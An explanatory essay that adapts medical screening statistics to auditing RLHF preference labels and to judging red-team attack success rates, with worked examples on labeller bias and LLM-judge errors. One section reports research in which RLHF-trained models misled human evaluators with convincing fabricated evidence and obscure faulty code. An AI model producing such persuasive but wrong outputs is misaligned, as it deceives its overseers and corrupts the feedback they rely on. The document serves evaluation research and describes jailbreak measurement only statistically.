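*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers et al., 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women in a Swedish screening programme to AI-supported reading or standard reading by two radiologists. Screening detected 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it, with no increase in false alarms. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12% less common in the AI group, but the difference was not statistically significant.

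Because the trial took place during real screening, cancer was as rare as usual, and radiologists' decisions affected patients. Each woman's images went through only one of the two procedures, so no radiologist could remember them from an earlier session. Later diagnoses revealed cancers that screening had missed.

The trial needed about 400 times as many cases as the breast ultrasound study. It also compared whole screening procedures, so the overall results don't show which radiologists the AI helped or whether it changed how strict they were. Researchers can use a reader study to investigate those questions before a hospital adopts a tool.

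A company could run a similar trial by randomly assigning real chatbot answers to review with or without an LLM judge's comments. It would then need to find out which bad answers the reviewers had missed. Missed cancers often cause symptoms later, but a user who receives a wrong answer may never discover or report the mistake.

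## Would the design improve preference labelling for RLHF?

A fully crossed design would be wasteful for collecting preference labels but good for checking a small sample of them. There is no published example of such a check, so the argument for it relies on medical methods, arithmetic and a few experiments in which people judged AI outputs.

### Why labelling differs from a reader study

A reader study produces an estimate, such as how much a new scanner improves radiologists' average AUC. Preference labelling produces training data for a reward model, which scores the language model's responses. The usual reward model assumes that the chance of a person preferring response *y* to response *y′* depends on the gap between their scores:

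$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-[r(x,y) - r(x,y')]}}$$

Here *x* is the prompt and *r* is the score. If 90% of labels favour *y*, the score gap is 2.20. If a fifth of the labels were instead decided by coin toss, only 82% would favour *y* and the gap would shrink to 1.52, but *y* would still score higher. Suppose labellers choose the longer of two equally good responses 60% of the time. The reward model learns to score the longer response about 0.41 higher, and collecting more labels makes that estimate more precise without removing the bias. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites research in which RLHF greatly amplified a slight preference for length in the labels.

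Random mistakes are therefore less harmful than shared ones, so there is less reason to collect many opinions on each pair. If 50 labellers gave 50,000 labels in total, a fully crossed design would cover only 1,000 pairs, or 500 if it compared two interfaces. Collecting one label per pair would cover 50,000 pairs.

Some developers choose a middle course. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, had three to five people compare each pair of responses on a scale from −3 to 3. They kept the three most similar labels for each pair. They then dropped the 10% of pairs on which those three differed by more than two points, and the 22% whose average rounded to zero. Kappa rose from 0.489 to 0.878.

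That rise is weak evidence of the labels' quality. If five people chose between two responses by tossing coins, at least three would always agree, and keeping those three would produce perfect agreement. The filter may still be useful for training. A reward model trained on the filtered data ranked first among more than 140 on a standard test in October 2024. But anyone who wants to study the labellers needs the discarded labels. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), which drew on more than 6,400 people, left pairs with large disagreements out of training but published them with the rest.

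### Skill in a forced choice

Strictness drops out when a labeller has to pick one of two responses, because someone who dislikes both must still choose. If researchers know which response is better, the labeller is right whenever the worse response seems worse. The chance of this is the AUC, so for an unbiased labeller:

$$\text{share correct} = \text{AUC}, \qquad d' = \sqrt{2}\,z(\text{share correct})$$

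A labeller who is right about 76% of pairs has an AUC of 0.76 and a d′ of 1.0.

The first equation holds for any distribution of evidence, while the second requires normal distributions with equal variances. Both assume that people judge a response the same way whether they see it alone or beside another, and that each pair is a random combination of a good response and a bad one. In preference labelling, the two responses answer the same prompt, so differences between prompts partly cancel out. Labellers may therefore do better than when rating the same responses one at a time.

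Forced choice also simplifies the statistics. Each choice is either right or wrong, so analysts can fit a crossed mixed model directly to the choices, with labellers and pairs as random effects. The audit proposed below uses an MRMC design but doesn't need the special MRMC methods of analysis.

### A preference for the first or the longer response

Suppose a labeller is right about 96% of pairs when the better response comes first, and 64% when it comes second. The overall share is 80%, which would give a d′ of 1.19. That is too low, because the labeller's preference for the first response has added errors that have nothing to do with skill. Using the two shares separately removes it:

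$$d' = \frac{z(0.96) + z(0.64)}{\sqrt{2}} \approx 1.49$$

Without the position preference, this labeller would be right about 85% of pairs. Randomising the order of the responses stops the preference from favouring either one in the long run, but the preference still adds noise.

Randomising the order does not correct for a preference for length, because the longer response is still longer in either position. Suppose the same labeller instead chose correctly in 96% of pairs where the better response is longer and 64% where it is shorter. If the better response is longer in 80% of pairs, the labeller is right 90% of the time and appears to have a d′ of 1.78. If it is longer in only 20% of pairs, the labeller is right 70% of the time and appears to have a d′ of 0.76.

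In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of LLM judges, people chose the longer response in 60.2% of comparisons, and the judges chose it in 64.9%. Neither figure measures bias by itself, since longer responses may often be better. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites research in which training methods that reduced the influence of length also made reward models worse at predicting people's preferences. This could mean that length is a sign of quality, or that the test labels were also biased towards longer responses. Testing on pairs where the better response is known could distinguish between these explanations.

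Position can be just as hard to interpret. In the data from Wang and colleagues, labellers preferred the second response in 41.6% of pairs and the first in 36.5%. The researchers suggest that stronger models may have written more of the second responses, or that labellers favoured whichever response they read last. Scores for the individual responses show a similar gap, but labellers gave those scores while viewing both responses, so the order could have affected them too. Showing the same pairs in both orders would distinguish between the two explanations.

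### A crossed audit inside ordinary labelling

Suppose 200 people each supply 2,000 labels. The company picks 20 of them at random and mixes 240 audit judgments into each person's ordinary work:

| Part of the audit | Judgments per person | Selection | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 100 | Random sample of current work, the same for all 20 people | How much choices depend on the labeller and on the pair |
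| Seeded pairs | 100 | Pairs with a known better response, the same for all 20 people | Skill, and any preference for position or length |
| Repeats in the same order | 20 | Drawn from the ordinary pairs | Each person's own inconsistency |
| Repeats in reverse order | 20 | Drawn from the other ordinary pairs | The effect of position, after allowing for inconsistency |

The audit uses 4,800 of the project's 400,000 labels, or 1.2%, and the labels on ordinary pairs can still go into the training data.

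For the seeded pairs, the company can use mathematical problems with checkable answers and programs that pass or fail their tests. Each seeded pair appears in one order for half the labellers and in reverse for the rest, and the better response is the longer one in half of the pairs. Many of the errors should be the current model's own rather than planted. Seeded pairs can't cover matters of taste, so the audit must rely on the ordinary pairs and the repeats for those.

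Reverse-order repeats are hard to interpret without same-order ones. If people change their minds on 25% of pairs repeated in reverse order and 15% of pairs repeated in the same order, position probably accounts for only about 10 percentage points. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) recommends at least 15 to 20 repeats per person, each separated from the original by at least 20 other items and preferably shown in a different session.

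One hundred seeded pairs are enough for a rough check of an individual labeller. For the labeller with shares of 96% and 64%, the 95% interval for d′ would run from about 1.0 to 2.0. The audit is therefore more useful for describing labellers as a group than for deciding whom to dismiss.

The design can also test changes to the labelling process. Suppose the 20 people judge the seeded pairs on two interfaces, in sessions far enough apart for them to forget the pairs, and the share correct rises from 80% to 83%. If an analyst treated all 2,000 differences as independent, the 95% interval for the gain might run from 0.5 to 5.5 points. But if the gain had a standard deviation of 15 points between pairs and 4 points between people, the correct interval would run from about −1 to 7, and the company would have no clear reason to switch.

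To run the analysis, the company has to record who made each choice, when, and in which order the responses appeared. The same records can improve training. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes models that give each labeller a parameter for how closely their choices follow the reward scores. *PEBS* (2026) adjusts for differences in how people use a rating scale. However, a model that learns the scores and the labellers' reliability from the same labels may treat a labeller who correctly disagrees with the majority as unreliable, and seeded pairs provide an outside check on this.

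### When training makes errors harder to see

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether RLHF teaches a model to seem correct without being correct. They trained small models on two tasks. In QuALITY, the model answered a question about a long passage and argued for its answer. In APPS, it wrote a program. Thirty-five people had three minutes to check each answer, with the passage available, and ten students had ten minutes to check each program. Each test used 250 questions, with outputs from before and after RLHF, and nobody saw the same question twice.

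Correctness barely improved, but people approved more outputs. The paper's "false positive" is a wrong output that an evaluator approved, which is a miss in the terms used here. Wen and colleagues calculated this rate only for questions that the model got wrong both before and after training:

| | QuALITY, reward model trained for the task | QuALITY, general reward model | APPS |
|---|---|---|---|
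| Wrong outputs approved | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |
| All judgments that were wrong | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Rise in approval, in points | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |

The abstract gives the increases as 24.1% on QuALITY and 18.3% on APPS, but these are percentage points. In relative terms, approval of wrong outputs rose by about 60% on both tasks.

Did the evaluators become less able to spot errors, or just more lenient? Wen and colleagues don't report how often people rejected correct outputs, so d′ and *c* can't be calculated exactly. The other figures still give a good indication. Approving one more wrong output raises both the approval rate and the error rate. Rejecting one more correct output raises the error rate but lowers approval. If the model's correctness stayed the same, then:

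$$\Delta\text{wrong approved} = \frac{\Delta\text{error} + \Delta\text{approval}}{2}, \qquad \Delta\text{correct rejected} = \frac{\Delta\text{error} - \Delta\text{approval}}{2}$$

As a share of all outputs, approvals of incorrect outputs rose by 10.8, 8.4 and 14.4 points in the three tests, while rejections of correct outputs changed by +4.8, −1.0 and about 0 points. If people had only become more lenient, those rejections should have fallen substantially, so most of the change was probably because people became worse at telling correct outputs from incorrect ones. Assuming a constant false-alarm rate, d′ would have fallen by about 0.6 on QuALITY and 0.5 on APPS.

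The same people judged both sets of outputs, so the change was in the outputs. The retrained model's arguments for wrong answers were more consistent, and its fabricated evidence was more convincing. Its faulty programs were harder to read, and some passed every test the evaluators wrote. An audit that reused last year's seeded pairs would miss a change like this.

The error rate rose for 71%, 76% and 90% of evaluators in the three tests, and paired t-tests across evaluators gave p-values of 0.003, 0.003 and 0.049. The t-tests account for differences between evaluators, and for chance variation in the questions to the extent that evaluators judged different ones. The programming result is the weakest because it comes from ten evaluators.

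*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2025) examines the original study's code and casts doubt on the cause of its results. On QuALITY, the reward model never saw the passage, and the language model saw such a short extract that 86% to 88% of the questions were unanswerable. Neither model could learn much about correctness, so training could reward little besides persuasion. When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full passages and used a newer model, training with the general reward model raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They did not rerun the human study or the other two settings.

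The original experiment is therefore weak evidence that ordinary RLHF produces misleading models. It is still good evidence about measurement, because people did approve more of the wrong outputs, and a company that tracked only approval would have seen an improvement.

### Do people give the same answer twice?

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistent ratings in two existing datasets that use a 100-point scale. PRISM contains ratings of chatbot responses, and PluriHarms contains ratings of how harmful prompts are. They used software to find pairs of similar prompts that the same person had rated, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the ratings differed by at least 15 points. In PluriHarms, 240 of 673 pairs (36%) were inconsistent. For PRISM, the paper gives 20% in one place and 55% in another at the same similarity threshold.

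Some of these differences could be reasonable, since similar prompts can receive different responses. The clearest evidence of inconsistency is 44 cases in PRISM in which the same person rated an identical exchange differently. One person rated the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. But Ghafouri and colleagues chose the 44 cases because the ratings differed by at least 15 points, so the cases don't show how common such inconsistencies are.

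PluriHarms also compared differently worded prompts. On three pairs that it treated as equivalent, 16.7% of people's ratings differed by more than 30 points between wordings. One person rated a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor 100 in one wording and 0 in another. The study had 100 people but only seven pairs of prompts, including the three equivalent ones, so it gives much more evidence about how people differ than about how often wording matters.

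A further measure, the inconsistency ratio, compares how much a person's ratings vary within one theme, such as self-harm, with how much they vary across random sets of prompts of the same size:

$$\text{Inconsistency}_{a,t} = \frac{\text{Var}_{a,t}}{E[\text{Var}^{\text{rand}}_a(t)]}$$

*a* is the person and *t* is the theme. Ghafouri and colleagues fitted a mixed model to the ratios of 97 people:

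| Source of variation in the ratio | Variance | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.008 | 11% |
| Themes | 0.036 | 51% |
| Residual | 0.026 | 37% |

Age, politics and other personal characteristics explained little of the variation in the ratio. The ratio varied much more by theme than by person, which suggests that a company would gain more from writing clearer instructions for difficult themes than from screening out a few people. These estimates describe variation in the ratio, not in the ratings, so they can't be used to plan the size of an audit.

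The ratio can also make careful raters look inconsistent, because someone who separates mild prompts from severe ones within a theme will give more varied ratings there. This matters because people with below-average ratios rated prompts as 13.2 points more harmful. Ghafouri and colleagues treat these people's ratings as more valid, and report that removing the less consistent people changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The filter would make the labels stricter, but without known answers, nobody can tell whether it would make them more accurate. Ghafouri and colleagues also leave open whether it would improve a reward model.

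### How the task changes people's answers

A 2025 experiment in *Bias in the Loop* shows that a small change to an interface can affect how strictly people judge AI outputs. In the experiment, 2,784 people checked figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from tables of companies' greenhouse gas emissions. The researchers had planted the errors. Half of the participants had to type in the correct figure when they rejected one, while the others only had to mark it as wrong.

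People who had to type a correction rejected fewer figures. They missed more errors but raised fewer false alarms. Their accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the others, and a regression showed no difference. The extra work therefore seems to have made people more lenient without making them less skilled. A preference-labelling interface could have a similar effect if it required an explanation for some answers but not for others.

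People in the experiment with a less favourable view of AI caught more errors, but they also rejected more correct figures, so at least part of the difference was strictness. Their higher overall accuracy doesn't prove greater skill, because four of the seven figures used for scoring were wrong, and if most people accept too readily, being stricter is enough to raise accuracy. A bonus for the most accurate 10% had no clear effect.

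### Errors that an audit can't average away

Participants in the same experiment caught 82% of spelling errors but only 31% of errors that required an understanding of the reporting rules. In one table, the AI's figure was correct but looked wrong to anyone unfamiliar with a technical distinction, and only 21% of people judged it correctly. If a company drew its labellers at random from this group, a majority vote of three would be right on that table about 11% of the time, and a majority vote of five about 7%. Seeded pairs would reveal the problem if someone knew to include that distinction.

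Working conditions might also bias many labellers in the same direction. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* suggests that prolonged stress could change which responses people reward, and that averaging across labellers would not remove the change if it affected many of them alike. This is a hypothesis, and there is no data on it yet from people labelling preferences. Having labellers repeat judgements at different times of day could detect shifts within each person, but not the effect of constant stress.

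An audit can't correct for an unrepresentative pool either. The results from its 20 labellers generalise to the 200 the company drew them from, who may not resemble the model's users. In *Bias in the Loop*, some participants had joined through a survey designed to represent American adults by age, sex and ethnicity, while the rest came directly from a crowdwork site. The crowdwork recruits performed like the survey participants who were most favourable to AI. *HelpSteer3-Preference* drew its labellers from 77 countries and regions, but because two contractors supplied them, this breadth doesn't show that the pool was representative.

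Better labels should produce a better reward model, but the audit doesn't test this directly. A company could train one reward model on labels from the old interface and another on labels from the new one, then compare them on unseen pairs with known answers. That would still be a single comparison between two groups of labellers. To see how much the benefit depends on who did the labelling, the company could divide the labellers into, say, five groups and train a pair of reward models on each group's labels.

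## Would the design improve the judging of red-team results?

A comparison of two models is fairer if the same people judge both models' outputs without knowing which model wrote them. There is no known red-team study of this kind, so the case for the full design rests on arithmetic, the medical studies and research on automated judges. Better judging also can't fix a poor definition of harm or a badly chosen list of prompts.

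### From requests to a rate

Researchers start with a list of harmful requests, turn them into prompts meant to get past a model's safeguards, and send each prompt to the model one or more times. A person or a program then decides whether each output counts as a success. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that the "attack success rate" is usually the share of requests for which the attack worked, even though the name suggests a share of attempts.

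| Step | Chance variation | Possible bias |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing requests | Other requests might be easier or harder to refuse | Some requests aren't harmful, or aren't what real attackers want |
| Making attempts | The model's answers vary from one attempt to the next | More attempts per request raise the rate |
| Judging outputs | Other evaluators might be stricter or more skilled | False alarms raise the rate and misses lower it |

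Chouldechova and colleagues argue that two rates can be compared only if they estimate comparable quantities and measure them accurately. They describe a published comparison in which a new attack method succeeded on 89% of requests and an older one on 31%. For each request, the researchers picked the most promising of 392 responses with the new method but generated only one response with the older method. If each response has a 1% chance of being harmful, 98% of requests will get at least one harmful response in 392 tries.

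The same arithmetic applies to judging errors. Suppose a model never produces anything harmful, but the judge wrongly flags 1% of responses at random. If an attack counts as a success when at least one of its 392 responses is flagged, the measured attack success rate will still be 98%.

### Eight judges, the same outputs

*What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers, of which 66 reported an attack success rate. Only five papers developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none. Most of the others took a definition from earlier work or left it to the judging model.

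Wan and colleagues then ran eight automated judges on the same 2,080 responses from two older models, Llama 2 and Llama 3. The first author labelled half, 520 from each model, and considered 48 of them (4.6%) harmful. On the labelled half, the attack success rate for a single model ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%, depending on the judge. All eight judges gave the same verdict on 928 of the 1,040 labelled responses. They disagreed on the other 112, which included 39 of the 48 harmful ones.

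The published counts for four of the judges are enough to calculate d′ and *c*:

| Automated judge | Harmful responses caught, of 48 | Harmless responses flagged, of 992 | Attack success rate | d′ | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | 41 | 27 | 6.5% | 2.98 | 0.43 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 45 | 20 | 6.3% | 3.58 | 0.26 |
| HarmBench classifier | 27 | 6 | 3.2% | 2.67 | 1.18 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 13 | 45 | 5.6% | 1.08 | 1.15 |

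The phrase search, which counts any response without a refusal as a success, gave twice the success rate that the HarmBench classifier did. Their d′ values are similar, so most of that gap comes from a difference in strictness. OpenAI Moderation came closest of the four to the human rate of 4.6%, but only because its 45 false alarms offset its 35 misses. A plausible overall rate is therefore poor evidence that a judge is accurate.

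The choice of judge reversed the ranking of the two models. The human labels showed little difference between them, with 4.2% of responses harmful for Llama 2 and 5.0% for Llama 3. The HarmBench classifier gave 4.4% and 1.9%, while OpenAI Moderation gave 3.5% and 7.7%. Of the two classifiers' gaps, only OpenAI Moderation's was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The HarmBench classifier missed 16 of Llama 3's 26 harmful responses, mostly fake news and fake reviews. OpenAI Moderation wrongly flagged 34 of Llama 3's responses, 32 of which were refusals, and many of those refusals mentioned bombs or other weapons.

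The cutoff for harm also affected the attack success rate. When one LLM judge scored harm from 1 to 5, the rate was 4.6% if a score of 3 or more counted as harmful, and 1.3% if only a 5 did.

With a single annotator, d′ measures how well a judge reproduces that person's labels. Wan and colleagues call the labels a reference point, not ground truth, and note that an annotator may be unable to tell whether a claim about an unfamiliar country is false. Having several people label the same responses would show how much the figure of 48 depends on the annotator.

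### When harm is rare, false alarms dominate

If π is the true share of harmful outputs, *H* the hit rate and *F* the false-alarm rate, the measured rate is on average:

$$p = H\pi + F(1-\pi)$$

Suppose 5% of outputs are harmful, and a panel has a hit rate of 0.90 and a false-alarm rate of 0.05. It flags 4.5% of all outputs correctly and 4.75% wrongly, so the measured rate is 9.25%. A second panel with the same hit rate but a false-alarm rate of 0.10 would measure 14% on the same outputs. If the true rate doubled to 10%, the first panel would measure 13.5%. Switching panels can therefore raise the measured rate by more than a doubling of the true rate would.

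The problem gets worse as harm gets rarer. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest estimates the share of views that go to content breaking its rules. If only 0.1% of content breaks a rule, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% makes about half of all flags wrong.

A crossed design removes much of this problem from a comparison. Suppose five people judge models A and B, of whose outputs 5% and 10% are harmful. Each person has a hit rate of 0.90, but their false-alarm rates differ:

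| Evaluator | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False-alarm rate | 2% | 3% | 5% | 7% | 8% |
| Measured rate, model A | 6.40% | 7.35% | 9.25% | 11.15% | 12.10% |
| Measured rate, model B | 10.80% | 11.70% | 13.50% | 15.30% | 16.20% |
| Gap | 4.40 | 4.35 | 4.25 | 4.15 | 4.10 |

The measured rate for model A nearly doubles from the most lenient evaluator to the strictest, but the gap between the models hardly changes. If evaluator 5 had judged only model A and evaluator 1 only model B, the safer model would have looked worse. All five gaps are slightly below the true 5 points because the errors inflate model A's rate more than model B's. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) makes the general point that equal error rates do not produce equal bias when the true rates differ.

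Crossing doesn't help if one model's outputs are harder to judge. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which half of each system's outputs are harmful and the judge is 80% accurate on both systems, but the measured rates are 46% and 60%. This happens if, for example, the hit and false-alarm rates are 0.76 and 0.16 for one system and 0.90 and 0.30 for the other. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) points out that the more successful of two attacks can even get the lower measured rate if a judge's error rates differ between them. A study therefore needs reference labels for both models' outputs to check whether people's error rates differ between the models.

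### Correcting the measured rate

Rogan and Gladen published a correction for imperfect medical screening tests in 1978. It solves the equation above for the true rate:

$$\hat\pi = \frac{p - F}{H - F}$$

The corrected rate is (0.0925 − 0.05)/0.85 for the first panel and (0.14 − 0.10)/0.80 for the second. Both equal 5%, so the correction removes the difference between the panels.

In practice, researchers have to estimate *H* and *F* from outputs with reference labels. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply the correction to LLM judges and include this extra uncertainty. For *n* judged outputs, plus $m_1$ harmful and $m_0$ harmless ones with reference labels, the variance is approximately:

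$$\text{Var}(\hat\pi) \approx \frac{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n} + \pi^2\,\dfrac{H(1-H)}{m_1} + (1-\pi)^2\,\dfrac{F(1-F)}{m_0}}{(H-F)^2}$$

Suppose the first panel gives one verdict on each of 2,000 outputs, and specialists provide reference labels for a random sample of 200 other outputs, 10 of which are harmful.

| Method | 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|
| Correction, if *H* and *F* were known exactly | 3.5% to 6.5% |
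| Correction, with *H* and *F* estimated from the 200 labels | 1.1% to 8.9% |
| Share harmful among the 200 labelled outputs, ignoring the panel | 2.0% to 8.0% |
| Correction with estimated rates, if *F* were 0.01 | 2.9% to 7.1% |

The correction is worthwhile with a false-alarm rate of 0.01, but with a rate of 0.05 the company would do better to ignore the panel's 2,000 verdicts and count the harmful outputs among the 200. Lee and colleagues found a similar limit with real data from Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. None of the seven LLM judges they compared was accurate enough for the correction to beat using the human labels directly.

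*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) adapts the idea to deciding whether a model's failure rate is below a limit. With a limit of 10%, the first panel's measured rate would be 13.5% for a model exactly at the limit. To allow for uncertainty in the 200 labels, the test would pass a model only if its measured rate were below about 10.4%, so the model measured at 9.25% would pass. Feng and colleagues warn that the approximations may be inaccurate when failures are rare or there are very few labels, and they leave open how to handle safety judgments on which the human labellers disagree.

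### When the correction fails

If the measured rate is lower than the estimated false-alarm rate, the corrected rate is negative. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) replaces such results with zero. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), the false-alarm rate for one dataset was estimated from only three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were negative. The correction also can't recover the true rate when a judge flags nothing, as happened in one test in *Catching One in Five* (2026).

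*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel et al., 2026) tested eight models and measured unsafe-response rates of 11.08% for plain requests and 18.65% under attack. It reports that the LLM judges tended to flag safe responses as unsafe. A false-alarm rate of about 11% would produce the plain-request figure even if every response were safe.

The human labels come from a partly crossed study. Nine reviewers all judged the same 40 responses. Reliability was 0.88 for the final verdict, but only 0.54 for whether a response treated the harmful behaviour as acceptable and 0.63 for whether it gave practical help. The final verdict can be more consistent than its parts because failing either one makes a response unsafe. One reviewer then labelled the other 819 responses, so most of the labels used to calibrate the LLM judges depend on one person's strictness.

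A more serious failure occurs when researchers estimate error rates on one model's outputs and apply them to another's. Suppose 5% of outputs are harmful for both models, but the panel's false-alarm rate is 0.05 on model A and 0.07 on model B. The measured rates of harmful outputs are then 9.25% and 11.15%. Correcting both with model A's error rates gives 5% and 7.2%, which widens the false gap between the models from 1.9 points to 2.2.

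The damage is much greater when *H* − *F*, or Youden's *J*, is small. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, used an LLM judge to compare two models' answers to biology questions with known solutions. One model was 4.8 points more accurate, but the raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind, and a correction with shared error rates put it 33.0 points behind. *J* was 0.09 for one model's answers and 0.38 for the other's. Using separate error rates avoided confidently ranking the wrong model first, but the interval for the difference in accuracy ran from about −64 to +53 points. Fiedler recommends reporting each model's *J*, and the difference between the two values, as warning signs.

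Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, found the same problem when comparing successive versions of coding agents. Reusing the old version's error rates raised the average error in the comparison from 3.8 to 19.5 points. The judges also accepted more faulty code from more capable agents. These studies concern correctness rather than harm, but a safer model's outputs could likewise be harder to judge than an older model's.

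An alternative, prediction-powered inference, corrects the measured rate by adding the average difference between the reference labels and the judge's verdicts. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) compares the Rogan-Gladen correction with more efficient methods of this kind. Fiedler found a refined version the most dependable. Prediction-powered inference needs labels for each model. If the labelled sample has a larger share of harmful outputs than the full set, the analyst must also reweight it, whereas the Rogan-Gladen correction needs no reweighting as long as *H* and *F* stay the same.

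### A study of two models

Suppose a company sends the same 1,000 prompts to models A and B, once each. A random sample of 200 prompts would contain only about 10 harmful outputs from model A, too few for a usable AUC. The company can enrich the sample by having a program score every output for risk and then choosing more of the prompts with risky outputs. Suppose the program flags at least one of the two outputs for 100 prompts. The company includes 80 of those prompts and 120 of the other 900, and shows both models' outputs for every prompt so that the comparison stays paired.

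If 40 of model A's harmful outputs are in the risky group and 10 are in the rest, the sample will contain about 33 harmful outputs from A. The first panel would flag about 31 outputs in the risky group and 7 in the other. The raw rate is 38 out of 200, or 19%, which describes the sample and not the model. To recover the real rate, each output counts in proportion to the number it represents:

$$\frac{31 \times \frac{100}{80} + 7 \times \frac{900}{120}}{1000} \approx 9.1\%$$

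Correcting for judging errors then brings this close to 5%. Each flag in the low-risk group adds 0.75 points to the measured rate, so a few careless judgments there can change it substantially. Pinterest's system uses the same principle, favouring risky and widely viewed content but giving everything some chance of selection.

The low-risk group is essential for finding harm that the program missed. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) had no such group, because it collected its 6,642 human labels only for outputs that an automated judge had already flagged. By the paper's counts, only 1,437 were harmful, although the percentages printed beside the counts are reversed. Other judges' accuracy on these outputs was often close to chance and varied with the model and the attack. In one comparison, the attack that looked most successful became the least successful after adjustment for false alarms.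 These results are good evidence about false alarms, but the sample leaves out the easy refusals and any harm the first judge missed, so the accuracy figures don't apply to outputs in general.

Specialists outside the panel would provide the reference labels, using a written definition of harm. The panel might have 10 people, each judging all 400 outputs in random order. Each person would see the original request and the output, but not the model's name, the risk score or any other verdict. They would first decide whether the output was harmful, then rate it from 1 to 6.

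The main result would be the difference between the models' reweighted rates, with an interval that treats both evaluators and prompts as random. The company could compute the interval by resampling both, or by fitting a crossed random-effects model that includes the sampling weights. The ratings would also give an AUC for each model. If the evaluators' hit or false-alarm rates differed between the models, the company would correct each model's reweighted rate using the hit and false-alarm rates for that model, or rely on the reference labels.

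### Rarity and strictness

Reweighting restores the real mix of outputs, but people who notice many harmful outputs in an enriched set may judge more strictly than they would with the real one.

The first panel's rates correspond to a d′ of 2.93 and a criterion *c* of 0.18. Suppose that criterion is ideal when 5% of outputs are harmful, and evaluators adjust fully to a sample in which 17% are. Their *c* would fall to −0.27, and their false-alarm rate would rise from 5% to about 12%. After reweighting, the measured rate would be about 16% instead of 9.25%, even though neither the model nor the evaluators' skill had changed. Real people may adjust much less. They may also become inattentive during a long run of harmless outputs and miss the rare harmful one, in which case an enriched study would overestimate their hit rate.

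A company could test whether the share of harmful outputs affects people's judgments by placing the same 20 harmful and 20 harmless outputs in two sets, one of 400 outputs with 5% harmful and one of 80 with 25% harmful. It would randomly assign people to the sets and compare *c* and d′ on the 40 shared outputs. If *c* differed, the company couldn't safely apply error rates from an enriched study to ordinary work. Concern about enriched test sets in medicine makes the experiment worth running, but it doesn't show how large the effect would be for people judging chatbots.

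### Choosing a definition and a list of threats

A panel can apply a definition consistently even if the definition is wrong. Chouldechova and colleagues give the deliberately absurd example of calling a response undesirable if it contains the word "hibiscus", a rule that evaluators could apply with an AUC of 1.

Real definitions of a successful attack conflict in less obvious ways. Suppose a model complies with a request for weapon instructions, but the instructions wouldn't work. Judges would count this as a success under a rule based on compliance, but might not under one based on likely consequences. Wan and colleagues counted compliance alone as success for weapons and hacking, but required plausible harm for fake news.

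Safety rules also vary between countries and products. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, note that a request about alcohol may be unacceptable in one country and ordinary in another. They gave 13 automated judges different safety policies and found that the judges mostly applied their own standard of harm instead. A company would need to decide which policy its human evaluators should follow, then check whether they also apply their own standard.

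Researchers make a similar choice when they decide which requests to include. One set of 160 supposedly harmful prompts included a request for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues examined the set's 10 prompts about political activities and judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy for only one, be borderline for seven, and be clearly acceptable for two. A high success rate on such prompts is weak evidence of danger.

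Even clearly harmful requests may not represent what attackers try. Maple and colleagues kept requests that had produced unsafe answers from at least two of 12 models, then favoured those that most models handled safely. Requests selected this way are useful for measuring how much an attack weakens safeguards, but not for estimating how often real users obtain harmful help. Estimating that would require evidence about who attacks the model, what they want and how many times they try. A red team that only wants to know whether a safeguard can fail does not need a rate, because one confirmed dangerous output shows that it can.
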